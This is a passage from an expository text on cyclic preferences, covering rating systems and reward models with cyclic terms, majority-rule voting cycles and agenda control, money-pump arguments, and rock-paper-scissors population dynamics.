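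This happens because Elo rewards a high overall win rate. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, prove that Elo ranks players by average win rate if every pairing is equally likely and the number of games grows without limit. Here the second player averages 70% and the first only 55%, so a tournament that gives its prize to the highest-rated player would not choose the first, even though that is the only player with no losing matchup.

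Average win rates also depend on who else is playing. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that adding near-copies of a contestant can distort Elo ratings. In rock-paper-scissors, all three ratings are equal. Adding a second copy of rock gives paper the highest rating and scissors the lowest, because paper now wins more of its games and scissors fewer, even though the result of each matchup is unchanged.

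### Models with a cyclic term

A model can avoid these errors by giving each contestant more than one number. Bertrand and colleagues use two and predict the log-odds with the disc game rule from the last section. With three contestants, two numbers each are enough to reproduce any results exactly, with or without a cycle.

When the contest is transitive, a player's two numbers are its strength and its consistency, meaning how reliably it beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones. The predicted log-odds are the difference in strength multiplied by both players' consistencies. In the example where Elo fails, the first player is strong but inconsistent, and the model ranks all three players correctly.

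Bertrand and colleagues tested this on results tables from many games, hiding a fifth of the pairings and predicting them from the rest. On average across the games, their model predicted better than Elo, and the gains were larger for games that players regard as cyclic, such as a simplified form of poker. They also fitted it to records of strong human players. In chess, the fitted model was fully transitive once they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times. In the strategy video game StarCraft II, it was less transitive, even for pairs with more than 200 games.

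Other models keep the rating and add a cyclic term to it. A recent example comes from language model training, where developers commonly build a *reward model* that learns to score responses from people's choices between pairs of them. Reward models usually use Bradley-Terry, so their scores can't represent cyclic preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a disc-game term to the difference between two responses' scores, and computes that term from a short list of further numbers for each response.

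They first tested it on artificial preferences with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beats all three. The models learned in two stages. Accuracy rose from 50% to 75% as they learned that the fourth response beats the others, which settles three of the six pairs and leaves the other three to chance. It then rose to 100% as they learned the cycle. The model with a separate score got through the first stage faster than one with only disc-game terms. Huang and colleagues also prove that, for some cycles, a model with only disc-game terms cannot represent a response that beats every member, however many terms it has. Adding a separate score removes the problem, because a high enough score outweighs any cyclic term.

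The gains were smaller on real preferences. In a test of picking out good responses, Huang and colleagues raised a small model's accuracy from 55.93% with Bradley-Terry to 57.63%, and a larger model's from 70.10% to 70.95%. This doesn't establish that people's preferences are cyclic, since the extra term also helps with transitive preferences whose strengths don't add across pairs. Training also didn't cleanly separate overall quality from cyclic advantage. In theory the numbers behind the cyclic term should average zero, but in the model the team checked they didn't, so the term probably captured some overall quality too.

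Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, do without a single ranking. They train on the verdicts of language-model judges, which often prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Asking the judge about several criteria separately reduced these cycles but didn't eliminate them. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for the model that does best against its worst-case rival on its worst criterion, with a penalty that keeps the rival close to a reference model. Such a model exists even when every response loses to some other response.

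### When one rating is enough

Despite these failures, a single rating often predicts better than a model that allows for cycles. Tang, Wang and Jin examined eight large sets of results, seven from chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, the board game Renju and the card game Hearthstone, and one from a website where people compare language models' answers.

They first tested whether the Bradley-Terry model was true. For most of the sets, they fitted the model to one half of the games, then checked whether adding ratings estimated from the other half improved its predictions for the first half. If the model were true, the extra information could not help. It did help, and they rejected the model in all eight sets. That isn't evidence of cycles, because the model would also fail if a player's skill changed or if the odds in a contest didn't multiply.

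Then they predicted each game from the games before it. They compared three methods that rate each player on a single scale (Elo and its relatives Glicko and TrueSkill), a disc-game model, and a simple record of how each pair had done so far. One of the single-scale methods was the most accurate in seven of the eight sets, though the difference was negligible for language models. The exception was Hearthstone, where the contestants were 27 types of card deck.

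Tang and colleagues explain this by the number of games. A richer model can come closer to the truth, but it has more to learn and predicts poorly while it learns. The chess data contain 11.6 million games among 185,000 players, who form 17 billion possible pairs, so over 99.9% of pairs never met. The 27 Hearthstone decks form only 351 pairs, with an average of 178 games each. In simulations with 100,000 games, Elo performed better among 1,000 players, while among 100 players the richer models could overtake it as games accumulated.

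A single rating per player is usually enough to predict the result between two people who have never played each other. But Tang and colleagues warn that Elo can permanently rank players in the wrong order if some pairings are much more common than others, even when the better of any two players does at least as well as the other against every opponent.

Ratings can also predict almost every match correctly when no player can keep the lead. If 1,000 players are in a strict order, except that the third beats the first, ratings in that order predict the right favourite in all but one of the 499,500 pairs. But every player loses to someone, and under the replacement rule the lead would cycle endlessly among the top three.

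## Votes and trades that return to where they began

Ann, Ben and Cara must divide £100 among themselves by majority vote. They start with (50, 50, 0), which gives Ann and Ben £50 each and Cara nothing. Cara proposes (60, 0, 40), and it passes because she and Ann both gain. Ben, who now has nothing, proposes (0, 45, 55), and he and Cara vote for it. But Ann and Ben both prefer (50, 50, 0) to that, so a third vote restores the original division.

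When three people divide a sum of money by majority vote, every division loses to some other division, because at least one person has a positive share that the other two can vote to take and split between them. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, and majority votes can keep replacing one division with another indefinitely.

If the group can also vote to waste money, a series of majority votes can leave everyone worse off. Suppose they start with a nearly equal split of £100, (34, 33, 33). This loses to (35, 34, 0), which loses to (36, 0, 1), which loses to (0, 1, 2). Each vote gives two people £1 more and takes everything from the third. After three votes, £3 is left.

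### When a policy is unbeatable

Dividing money is an extreme case because people's interests conflict directly. Other political questions leave more room for compromise. Political scientists study them with the *spatial model*, in which each policy is a point and each voter has a favourite policy, called an *ideal point*. In the simplest version, a voter prefers whichever of two policies is closer to their ideal point. If policies differ on only one issue and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's ideal point is a Condorcet winner.

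With two or more issues there is usually no such winner. The economist Charles Plott worked out in 1967 when one exists. If there is an odd number of voters who all have different ideal points, one voter's ideal must be the winning policy, and the other voters must form pairs whose ideals lie in exactly opposite directions from it (Miller 2014, *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*).

If more than half of the ideal points lie on one side of a straight line through a policy, a small step towards that side, at right angles to the line, brings the policy closer to all of them, so a majority votes for the step. Therefore, no line through an unbeatable policy can have a majority of the ideal points on one side. Opposite pairs guarantee this, because any line through the policy that has one member of a pair on its left has the other on its right.

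Suppose a five-member council sets spending on schools and roads, in millions. One member wants (50, 50). Two others want (60, 50) and (40, 50), and the last two want (50, 60) and (50, 40). They form exact pairs, so (50, 50) beats every other budget. Now suppose the member who wanted (50, 60) decides that schools should get 52. The budget (51, 49.9) then beats (50, 50) by three votes to two:

| Member's ideal | Squared distance to (50, 50) | Squared distance to (51, 49.9) | Votes for |
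|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) | 0 | 1.01 | (50, 50) |
| (40, 50) | 100 | 121.01 | (50, 50) |
| (60, 50) | 100 | 81.01 | (51, 49.9) |
| (52, 60) | 104 | 103.01 | (51, 49.9) |
| (50, 40) | 100 | 99.01 | (51, 49.9) |

Every other budget now loses to something too. One member's small change of mind was enough to remove the Condorcet winner.

The condition is just as strict for larger electorates. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends it to electorates so large that voters form a continuous distribution. The share of voters who want to move the policy in any range of directions must still equal the share who want to move it in the opposite range.

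### From any policy to any other

When Plott's condition fails, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, as the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). His theorem assumes that there are at least two issues, that voters prefer policies closer to their own ideal and vote accordingly, and that any policy can come up for a vote. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he reached the same conclusion for much more general preferences.

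The proof uses *median lines*, which have no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. A policy that is not on a median line has a mirror image across that line. Voters whose ideal points are on the line are equally far from the policy and its mirror image, and voters on the far side of the line are closer to the mirror image. Together these voters are a majority, and they all prefer a policy just short of the mirror image to the original.

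If all the median lines cross at one point, that point is unbeatable, and reflecting a policy across any of the lines leaves it equally far from the point. If the lines don't all meet, any policy and the centre of the electorate lie on the same side of some median line. Reflecting the policy across that line moves it further from the centre. We can repeat this until the policy is so far out that it loses to the one we want to reach, which a final vote then adopts.

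For example, suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are voting on changes to two tax rates, in percentage points. Ann wants no change, (0, 0). Ben wants to raise the first tax by 4 points, (4, 0), and Cara wants to raise the second by 4 points, (0, 4). The line through any two of their ideals is a median line. Starting from a compromise of (1, 1), seven majority votes can go as follows:

| Vote | New policy | In favour |
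|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.9, 2.9) | Ben and Cara |
| 2 | (−2.8, 2.9) | Ann and Cara |
| 3 | (1, 6.7) | Ben and Cara |
| 4 | (1, −6.6) | Ann and Ben |
| 5 | (10.5, 2.9) | Ben and Cara |
| 6 | (−10.4, 2.9) | Ann and Cara |
| 7 | (1, 14.3) | Ben and Cara |

The second tax has now gone up by 14.3 points, although nobody wanted more than 4. All three prefer the original compromise and would restore it in an eighth vote.

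A chair who decides what comes to a vote and when voting stops could end the meeting after the seventh vote. McKelvey concluded from the theorem that such a chair who also knows everyone's preferences could get almost any result, including one that everybody else dislikes, without losing a vote.

### Limits on the agenda setter

According to *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989), such a chair must know every voter's preferences and be free to make as many proposals as necessary, however extreme. Voters must also act on tiny differences. In the fourth vote above, Ann agrees to replace a 6.7-point rise in the second tax with a 6.6-point cut because the cut is very slightly closer to what she wants.

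The number of proposals depends on how far the voters are from meeting Plott's condition. Feld and colleagues measure this with the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every median line. If its radius is *r*, a policy beats any policy more than 2*r* further from the yolk's centre, so one vote can move the policy outward by at most 2*r*.

In the tax example the yolk's radius is about 1.2, so each vote can move the policy up to about 2.3 points outward. On the council the radius is about 0.5 million, while the members' ideal budgets are up to 20 million apart. Cutting road spending from 50 million to 10 million while leaving school spending at about 50 million would take around 40 votes, and the budgets in between would swing back and forth across the range of options. Feld and colleagues expect that yolks are usually small compared with the spread of voters' ideals, especially when there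 are many voters.

Moving towards the centre is much easier. From any starting policy, a chair can reach any policy closer to the centre of the yolk in at most two votes.

A rule against large changes makes outward movement harder still. In an example from Feld and colleagues, the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal may differ from the current policy by more than 6 units. Without that limit, one vote can move the policy up to 2 units outward. With it, a policy 10 units from the centre can move outward by at most 0.58 units in one vote, and a policy 30 units from the centre by at most 0.2.

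Parliamentary procedure in Britain and the United States normally puts the existing policy to the vote last. Any proposal that replaces it must therefore beat it directly, so the chair can do just as well by making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Voters can also look ahead. Suppose Cara is the chair, the current division of the £100 is (50, 50, 0), and she announces two votes in advance. The first is between (50, 50, 0) and (60, 0, 40), and the second is between the winner and (0, 45, 55). If everyone votes for the better of the two options in front of them, (60, 0, 40) wins the first vote and (0, 45, 55) wins the second, giving Cara £55. But Ann can see that if (60, 0, 40) wins, she will end up with nothing. She votes for (50, 50, 0) instead, as does Ben, and it wins both votes.

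Cara can still get her £55 by changing the order of the votes. She puts (0, 45, 55) against (50, 50, 0) first, with the winner to face (60, 0, 40). Ben would like to keep his £50, but if (50, 50, 0) wins the first vote, Ann and Cara will replace it with (60, 0, 40) and leave him with nothing. If (0, 45, 55) wins, it will also beat (60, 0, 40), and he will get £45. So he votes with Cara for (0, 45, 55).

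In 1984, the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast found the exact limit on what an agenda can produce. One policy *covers* another if it beats that policy and everything that policy beats. When voters look ahead and know the agenda in advance, no agenda can produce a policy that the existing policy covers. Here (50, 50, 0) beats (0, 45, 55) but does not cover it, because (0, 45, 55) beats (60, 0, 40) and (50, 50, 0) does not. In the spatial model, the result under this limit can't be more than 4*r* further from the centre than the existing policy.

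Miller had proposed the *uncovered set* in 1980, which consists of every policy that no other policy covers. Each policy in the set can beat any other either directly or through one intermediate vote. McKelvey later showed that the set lies within 4*r* of the centre of the yolk, or about 2 million for the council. Miller reports that theoretical models of party competition, coalition building and look-ahead voting all lead to results in this set. So even if a cycle runs through every possible policy, many ways of making decisions should still produce fairly central policies.

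### Why legislatures don't cycle endlessly

The economist Gordon Tullock posed the puzzle in the title of *Why so much stability* (1981). In a passage quoted in LegBranch's *Things Institutionalists Know that You Should* (2011), he observes that the real world has "no endless cycling" and that legislatures pass acts fairly quickly and then leave them alone.

Shepsle and Weingast answered that legislatures don't use pure majority rule. Their procedures restrict who can propose what, so many policies that would win a vote never get one. Miller's example is a rule that each proposal may change only one issue. On the council, the median preferred amount is 50 for schools and 50 for roads, so no change to one item alone can beat (50, 50). The budget (51, 49.9) does beat it, but the rule forbids that proposal because it changes both items.

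Such a rule produces a stable policy, but not necessarily a compromise. In the tax example, the median is zero for both taxes, so voting on one tax at a time leads to (0, 0), which is what Ann wants. Ben and Cara would both rather raise each tax by 2 points, but the rule doesn't let them propose both increases together. The stable policy also depends on how the rules define the issues, and would be different if members voted on the total tax rise and on the difference between the two taxes.

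The political scientist William Riker objected that legislatures also choose their own rules. If members disagree about policies, they will disagree about the rules that lead to those policies, so majorities could cycle among rules instead. Shepsle and Weingast replied that changing the rules often takes more than a simple majority, and that members who try to change them and fail risk punishment from those in charge.

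### Committees in the laboratory

*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (Fiorina and Plott, 1978) tested the theory on five-member committees. Members with conflicting interests chose a point on a plane by majority vote, and each member's payment depended on the committee's choice. Fiorina and Plott compared the results with predictions from models in economics, sociology, political science and game theory. When there was an unbeatable point, it predicted the results best. When there wasn't, the results were still more predictable than McKelvey's theorem had led people to expect.

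This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that a chain of votes exists but not that a committee will follow it. Nobody was steering these committees towards an extreme result, and Feld and colleagues argue that the theorem matters most when one person controls the agenda.

Later experiments gave mixed results. Kormendi and Plott's *Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules* (1980) gave members preferences without using money and found that the unbeatable point still predicted choices fairly well. But when McKelvey and Ordeshook let members trade votes, committees chose the unbeatable outcome less than half the time. They then ran experiments with open discussion and concluded in *Experiments on the Core* (1981) that an unbeatable point does not by itself determine what a committee does.

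Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, took two sets of preferences from the Fiorina and Plott experiments and had each committee decide repeatedly. As the experiment went on, choices moved away from the unbeatable point, the one that no alternative could defeat by majority vote. Removing that point made no noticeable difference to the stability of decisions. Committees seem to be less sensitive to whether Plott's condition holds than the theory suggests.

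### The money pump

A majority can have cyclic preferences even if every voter is consistent, as in Condorcet's example. An individual can have them too. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same, the drinker prefers the one with less sugar, so one lump beats two and two beats three. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three.

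Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. In their example, Mr. S. chooses among three academic jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full professor to associate, and associate to assistant, because he values each step up in rank at more than $500. But he prefers assistant to full professor, because the extra $1,000 matters more to him than the difference in rank.

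Suppose Mr. S. starts with the assistant professorship. The department head offers to make him an associate professor for $25, and he pays. He pays another $25 to become a full professor. The department head then remembers that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full professor, and offers him his first job back for $25 more. If Mr. S. accepts, he has the job he started with and $75 less, and the department head can start again. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

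He can't escape just by disliking payments. Gustafsson argues that anyone who prefers one thing to another must be willing to pay at least a little to exchange them, and the department head can charge that amount.

Davidson and colleagues also argue more directly that a rational choice is one to which no other option is preferred, and that Mr. S. has no such choice. Rabinowicz questions this in *Money Pump with Foresight*. A preference between two jobs shows which one Mr. S. should choose when only those two are available, but it doesn't follow that the other would be a bad choice if all three were.

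### Seeing the pump coming

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected that the pump works only on people who don't foresee it. If Mr. S. knows what the department head is planning, he can refuse to take part.

He can avoid paying to return to the job he started with by using *backward induction*, which means reasoning from the last decision to the first. Which trade he should refuse depends on his preferences. Suppose he knows that there will be at most three offers and that refusing one ends them all. If he reached the third offer, he would accept it, since he prefers assistant to full professor. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him an assistant professor who is $75 poorer. He would rather be an associate professor who is $25 poorer, so he would refuse the second offer. He therefore accepts the first, pays $25, and ends up with a job he prefers to the one he started with.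 If he instead preferred being an assistant professor who is $75 poorer to being an associate professor who is $25 poorer, he would accept the second offer. Accepting the first would then lead him back to his original job with $75 less, so he would refuse it.

Rabinowicz replied with a pump that works even on someone who looks ahead. The department head still makes three offers, but now a refusal doesn't end them. If Mr. S. says no, he gets the same offer again at the next stage. His final position depends only on how many offers he has accepted:

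| Offers accepted | Job | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assistant professor | $0 |
| 1 | Associate professor | $25 |
| 2 | Full professor | $50 |
| 3 | Assistant professor | $75 |

Mr. S. prefers each row to the one above it, so he would accept any offer at the last stage, whichever row he was in. Knowing this, he also accepts at the second stage, because refusing would leave him one row higher at the end. At the first stage, refusing would leave him a full professor who has paid $50, and he prefers to be an assistant professor who has paid $75, so he accepts again. He could have kept his first job without paying anything by refusing all three offers. Rabinowicz proves that he accepts every offer with any number of jobs in the cycle and any number of rounds.

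Backward induction requires Mr. S. to predict what he would do after refusing an offer that he should rationally have accepted. If he had already made one irrational decision, he might not trust himself to make rational ones later, and the argument for accepting the first offer would then fail.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem with a different set of offers. With the same jobs, Mr. S. starts as a full professor and receives up to three offers from the department head, and accepting any of them ends the process. The first offer is to keep his job for $25. If he refuses, he can swap it for the associate professorship, and if he refuses that too, for the assistant professorship.

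At the last offer, he would choose to be an assistant professor rather than a full professor. The second offer would therefore be a choice between associate and assistant, and he would take associate. At the first offer, he is choosing between paying $25 to remain a full professor and becoming an associate professor, so he pays $25 to keep a job he already had. Since every recommended choice ends the process, the argument doesn't depend on his trusting his judgement after a mistake.

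If Mr. S. would always pay one cent more for the next job in the cycle, whatever he had already paid, a long enough list of offers would lead him to pay more than a million dollars at the start.

Rabinowicz nevertheless doubts that being exploitable proves someone irrational. If you expect to be brainwashed tomorrow, you have good reason to distrust the beliefs you will hold then. But a bookmaker who knows this can offer you bets today and tomorrow that each look good when you take them and together guarantee a loss. Cyclic preferences among jobs might also rest on good reasons, since jobs differ in several ways that matter.

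Someone with cyclic preferences could also decide at the start to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. Rabinowicz agrees that this would defeat the money pump, but does not think rationality requires it, because each decision should be rational when the person makes it. Gustafsson rejects the plan as a defence and blames the preferences. Paying the first $25 makes sense for Mr. S. only because his preferences form a cycle.

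## Populations in which the winning type spreads

In the cases so far, only one option, such as a law, a budget or a job, was in place at a time. A population contains many types at once, and a successful type becomes more common without immediately replacing the others. As it spreads, it changes the competition the others face. One type may take over, the types may settle into a steady mixture, or they may cycle endlessly. Which of these happens depends partly on how much each win is worth.

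### The replicator equation

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, assume that each individual plays one strategy all its life and that its offspring play the same one. A type's share of the population then grows at the type's growth rate minus that of the whole population. Suppose 20 individuals out of 100 belong to a type that grows by 5% a year, while the other 80 grow by 1%. The whole population grows by 1.8%, so the first type's share grows by about 3.2%, from 20% to 20.6% of the population.

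Taylor and Jonker then let payoffs set the growth rates. Let xᵢ be the share of type i and aᵢⱼ what it earns against type j. If individuals meet at random, type i earns on average

fᵢ = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ,

and the average payoff in the whole population is f̄ = x₁f₁ + … + xₙfₙ. The *replicator equation* gives the speed at which each share changes:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A type's share grows at a proportional rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. A type whose payoff is 1 above the average multiplies its share by about 2.7 in one unit of time, if that advantage lasts.

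The replicator equation can also arise from imitation, without births or deaths. In their survey *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) derive it by assuming that individuals occasionally compare themselves with someone chosen at random. If the other person earns more, they switch to that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings.

Only differences in payoff matter, so adding the same amount to every type's payoff against rock, for example, changes nothing. We can therefore set the payoff for a draw to zero. Under this equation, a type with a share of zero stays at zero, so new types never appear.

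### When one type takes over

In a symmetric zero-sum game, one player's gain is another's loss, so the average payoff is always zero. A Condorcet winner gets a positive payoff against every other type and zero against its own, so it earns more than the average as long as any other type exists. Its share therefore always rises and approaches 100%.

Suppose rock, paper and scissors win or lose 1 against each other, and a fourth type, v, beats each of them but wins only 0.1. When v has share x of the population, it earns 0.1(1 − x) on average, and it needs about 92 units of time to grow from 1% to 99%. The other three types keep cycling as v spreads, but more and more slowly, because they meet one another less often. If their swings are small, they complete a little over four cycles in that time.

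Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, prove a more general result for these zero-sum populations. Every type that appears in no Nash equilibrium dies out. If some equilibrium includes every type, then from almost every starting state, the population returns arbitrarily close to that state again and again.

Their theorem implies that every type outside the top cycle dies out, because no equilibrium includes such a type. Some mixture of the top cycle's members at least breaks even against each member and beats every outsider. An equilibrium that included outsiders would therefore lose to this mixture on average, but an equilibrium strategy in a symmetric zero-sum game never loses on average.

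A type in the top cycle can still die out. Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A, each by a margin of 1. All four are in the top cycle, and under the replacement rule each of them keeps regaining the lead. But the only equilibrium is one third each of A, B and D. Against that mixture, C beats D but loses to A and B, so it loses 1/3 on average. In a population, C dies out while A, B and D go on cycling.

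Populations also settle down in games with shared interests, where the two individuals who meet always receive the same payoff (aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ). The average payoff then rises at twice the variance of the types' payoffs until all the types still present earn the same. This makes the average payoff a potential function, so the population can't return to a state it has left.

The population may not end in the state with the highest average payoff. Suppose two individuals of type A earn 2 each when they meet, two of type B earn 1 each, and an A and a B earn nothing. If A's share is x, A earns 2x on average and B earns 1 − x. A takes over if its share starts above one third, and the average payoff rises to 2, but if A starts below one third, B takes over and the average rises only to 1.

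With shared interests, types also can't replace one another in a cycle. For type i to spread through a population of type j from any starting share, i must earn more than j against both types, so aᵢⱼ > aⱼⱼ and aᵢᵢ > aⱼᵢ. Since aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ, it follows that aᵢᵢ > aⱼⱼ. Each type that takes over therefore earns more against its own kind than the type it replaced, so a series of takeovers can't lead back to an earlier type.

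### Three outcomes from the same cycle

Rock-paper-scissors need not be a zero-sum game. When animals fight over food, the harm from the loser's injuries may be greater than the value of the food, or much smaller. Suppose a win adds b to a player's payoff, a defeat subtracts a, and a draw leaves it unchanged. If r, p and s are the population shares of rock, paper and scissors, rock's average payoff is bs − ap, and the other two have corresponding payoffs.

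We can tell where the population is heading from the product of the three shares, rps. It is largest, at 1/27, when each type has one third, and it is zero when any type is missing. Its growth rate is the sum of the three types' growth rates, which is the sum of their payoffs minus three times the average payoff. The payoffs add up to b − a, because each share appears once with a gain and once with a loss. The average payoff is (b − a)(rp + ps + sr), because every meeting between different types brings in b and costs a. So the product grows at the rate

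(b − a)(1 − 3(rp + ps + sr)).

The second bracket equals half the sum of the squared differences between the shares. It is zero when the shares are equal and positive otherwise, so the sign of b − a determines the outcome.

| Stakes | Product of the shares | What the population does |
|---|---|---|
| b above a | Rises | Spirals in to one third of each type |
| b equal to a | Stays constant | Repeats the same loop |
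| b below a | Falls | Spirals out towards losing a type |

The ranking is the same in all three rows, so it can't tell us by itself whether the population will cycle.

With b = 2 and a = 1, a small departure from equal shares shrinks to about 30% of its size with every lap. With b = a = 1, a population that starts with 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors keeps the product of its three shares at 0.024, and each share keeps swinging between about 13% and 60%. If something disturbs this population, it moves to a new loop and stays there until it is disturbed again. With b = 0.55 and a = 1, small departures from equal shares nearly triple with every lap.

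Zhou (2016), in *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game*, explains why the stakes matter. Suppose most of a population plays the three signs equally often and a small group plays more rock. The group does as well as everyone else against the majority, but its members draw more often when they meet each other. If b is above a, a draw is worth less than the average of a win and a defeat, so the group falls behind and shrinks. If b is below a, the extra draws help the group grow. Zhou scores a draw as 1 and a defeat as 0, so the equal mixture is stable if a win is worth more than 2.

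The replicator equation assumes that shares change continuously. Taylor and Jonker also consider populations in which each generation replaces the previous one all at once. In their example, the payoff is 1 for a win, −1 for a defeat and slightly below zero for a draw, which makes equal shares stable under the continuous equation. With separate generations, equal shares are unstable because each generation's shares shift in response to the previous generation's shares. The population therefore overshoots, and these errors accumulate as it cycles.

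### When each matchup has its own stakes

In *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, Zeeman solved the case in which gains and losses differ between matchups. The population spirals in to a stable mixture if the product of the three winners' gains is larger than the product of the three losers' losses, follows a repeating loop if the products are equal, and spirals outward if the product of the losses is larger.

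The average gain can therefore be misleading. Suppose each defeat lowers a type's payoff by 1, two of the wins raise it by 2, and the third raises it by only 0.2. The average gain is 1.4, above the average loss of 1, but the population still spirals outward because the small third gain brings the product of the gains down to 0.8, below the product of the losses, which is 1.

In a zero-sum game, the winner gains exactly what the loser loses in each matchup, so the product of the gains always equals the product of the losses. Doubling the stake when rock meets scissors moves the equilibrium, as in the first section, but the population still repeats a loop around it.

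The theorem corrected a mistake by Taylor and Jonker, who had expected the swings in one three-type game to settle at a fixed size, whether they began larger or smaller. Zeeman showed that the two products are equal at the critical setting of Taylor and Jonker's game, and that just beyond it the population spirals outward. With three types, the replicator equation never produces swings that settle at a fixed size. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, it can do so with four types, and computer simulations with four types also show chaotic movement that never repeats.

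### Near-takeovers that keep getting longer

Hofbauer and Sigmund illustrate the outward spiral with a = 1 and b = 0.55. After enough cycles, the population spends most of its time with almost everyone playing the same sign. When that sign is rock, rock players and the population as a whole both earn about 0. Paper earns about 0.55 and scissors about −1, so paper multiplies at a rate of about 0.55 while scissors shrink at a rate of about 1.

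Let T be the time paper takes to become common and displace rock. During that time, scissors shrink at the rate 1, to a share of about e⁻ᵀ. Once paper has almost the whole population, scissors multiply at the rate 0.55, so they need a time of T/0.55 to become common again. Paper's near-takeover therefore lasts about 1.8 times as long as rock's. In general, each near-takeover lasts a/b times as long as the one before.

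If paper has a share of one in a thousand when rock takes over, the next few near-takeovers go roughly as follows.

| Leading type | Share of the next leader at the start | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 in 1,000 | 13 |
| Paper | 1 in 285,000 | 23 |
| Scissors | 1 in 8 billion | 42 |
| Rock | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 76 |

By its second near-takeover, rock leads for six times as long as it did the first time.

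This estimate ignores the time the population spends moving from one near-takeover to the next. Gaunersdorfer (1991) proves in *Time Averages for Heteroclinic Attractors* that this time hardly changes from lap to lap, so it matters less as the near-takeovers lengthen. The paper also proves that the ratio of successive near-takeover durations tends to a/b.

The population approaches a loop, called a *heteroclinic cycle*, that runs from all rock to all paper to all scissors and back to all rock. At each corner of the loop only one type is present, so nothing changes until a few individuals of the type that beats it arrive. The population comes closer to each corner on every lap but never reaches it.

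The same reasoning explains why Zeeman's condition uses products. When the stakes differ between matchups, each near-takeover lasts as long as the previous one, multiplied by the rate at which the next leader shrank during the previous near-takeover and divided by the rate at which it grows during the current one. Over a full lap, the durations are therefore multiplied by the product of the three losses divided by the product of the three gains. In the example with gains of 2, 2 and 0.2, this ratio is 1/0.8, so each lap takes 1.25 times as long as the last. If the ratio is below 1, the near-takeovers become shorter and the population moves back towards the mixture.

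Gaunersdorfer points out that it is hard to predict which type will lead at a distant date, because two populations that start out almost alike can leave a near-takeover at very different times. In a real population, a type's share can't fall as low as one in 10¹⁸, and chance would wipe the type out long before then.

### Averages over time

Someone who can't follow every swing might instead measure each type's average share over a long period. If b is greater than a, these averages settle at one third, as do the shares themselves.

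If b equals a, the shares never settle, but each averages one third over a full lap. Each share returns to its starting value after a lap, so each type's growth rate averages zero over that lap. The population's average payoff is always zero, so each type's payoff must average zero too. Rock's payoff is proportional to the share of scissors minus the share of paper, so those two shares must have the same average. The same argument applied to paper's payoff shows that rock and scissors have the same average, so all three averages are equal.

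If b is below a, even the averages keep moving. With a = 1 and b = 0.55, each near-takeover lasts about 45% of all the time that has passed by its end. When a near-takeover by rock ends, the averages so far are about 54% rock, 30% scissors and 16% paper. Paper then leads for so long that by the end of its turn the averages are 54% paper, 30% rock and 16% scissors. Gaunersdorfer proves that the averages approach a triangle and go round it for ever, taking longer each time. The triangle shrinks towards equal shares as b gets closer to a.

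A study that stopped at the end of rock's turn would make rock look like the most successful type, and a longer study could favour paper or scissors just as strongly. The same triangle appears when players switch to the best response to the current population.

### Three competing species

Ecologists found the lengthening cycles in a model of species competing for the same resources. In 1975, May and Leonard studied three species whose numbers, unlike shares, need not add up to a fixed total. Jaramillo, Mrad and Stepien (2023), in *Dynamics of a linearly-perturbed May-Leonard competition model*, write the equations as

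dm₁/dt = m₁(1 − m₁ − αm₂ − βm₃)

dm₂/dt = m₂(1 − βm₁ − m₂ − αm₃)

dm₃/dt = m₃(1 − αm₁ − βm₂ − m₃).

Here m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the sizes of the three populations, scaled so that each species would level off at 1 if it lived alone. α and β measure how much an individual of another species holds back growth, compared with an individual of the same species.

When α is above 1 and β is below 1, a few newcomers of species 2 grow at the rate 1 − β in a population where species 1 lives alone at its full size of 1. A few newcomers of species 3 decline at the rate α − 1. So species 2 beats species 1, and species 1 beats species 3. The equations stay the same when 1, 2 and 3 are relabeled as 2, 3 and 1, so species 3 beats species 2, which completes the cycle.

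The rate 1 − β corresponds to the gain b, and α − 1 corresponds to the loss a. The gain is larger than the loss when α + β is below 2, and all three species then settle at the same size, 1/(1 + α + β). If α + β is exactly 2, the total population settles at 1, and the species then cycle according to the replicator equation for rock-paper-scissors with equal gains and losses.

If α + β is above 2, the species take turns nearly taking over, and each near-takeover lasts longer than the one before. May and Leonard described these as swings of limited size with "ever increasing cycle time". With α = 2 and β = 0.45, the two rates are 1 and 0.55, so each near-takeover lasts about 1.8 times as long as the previous one, as in the example above.

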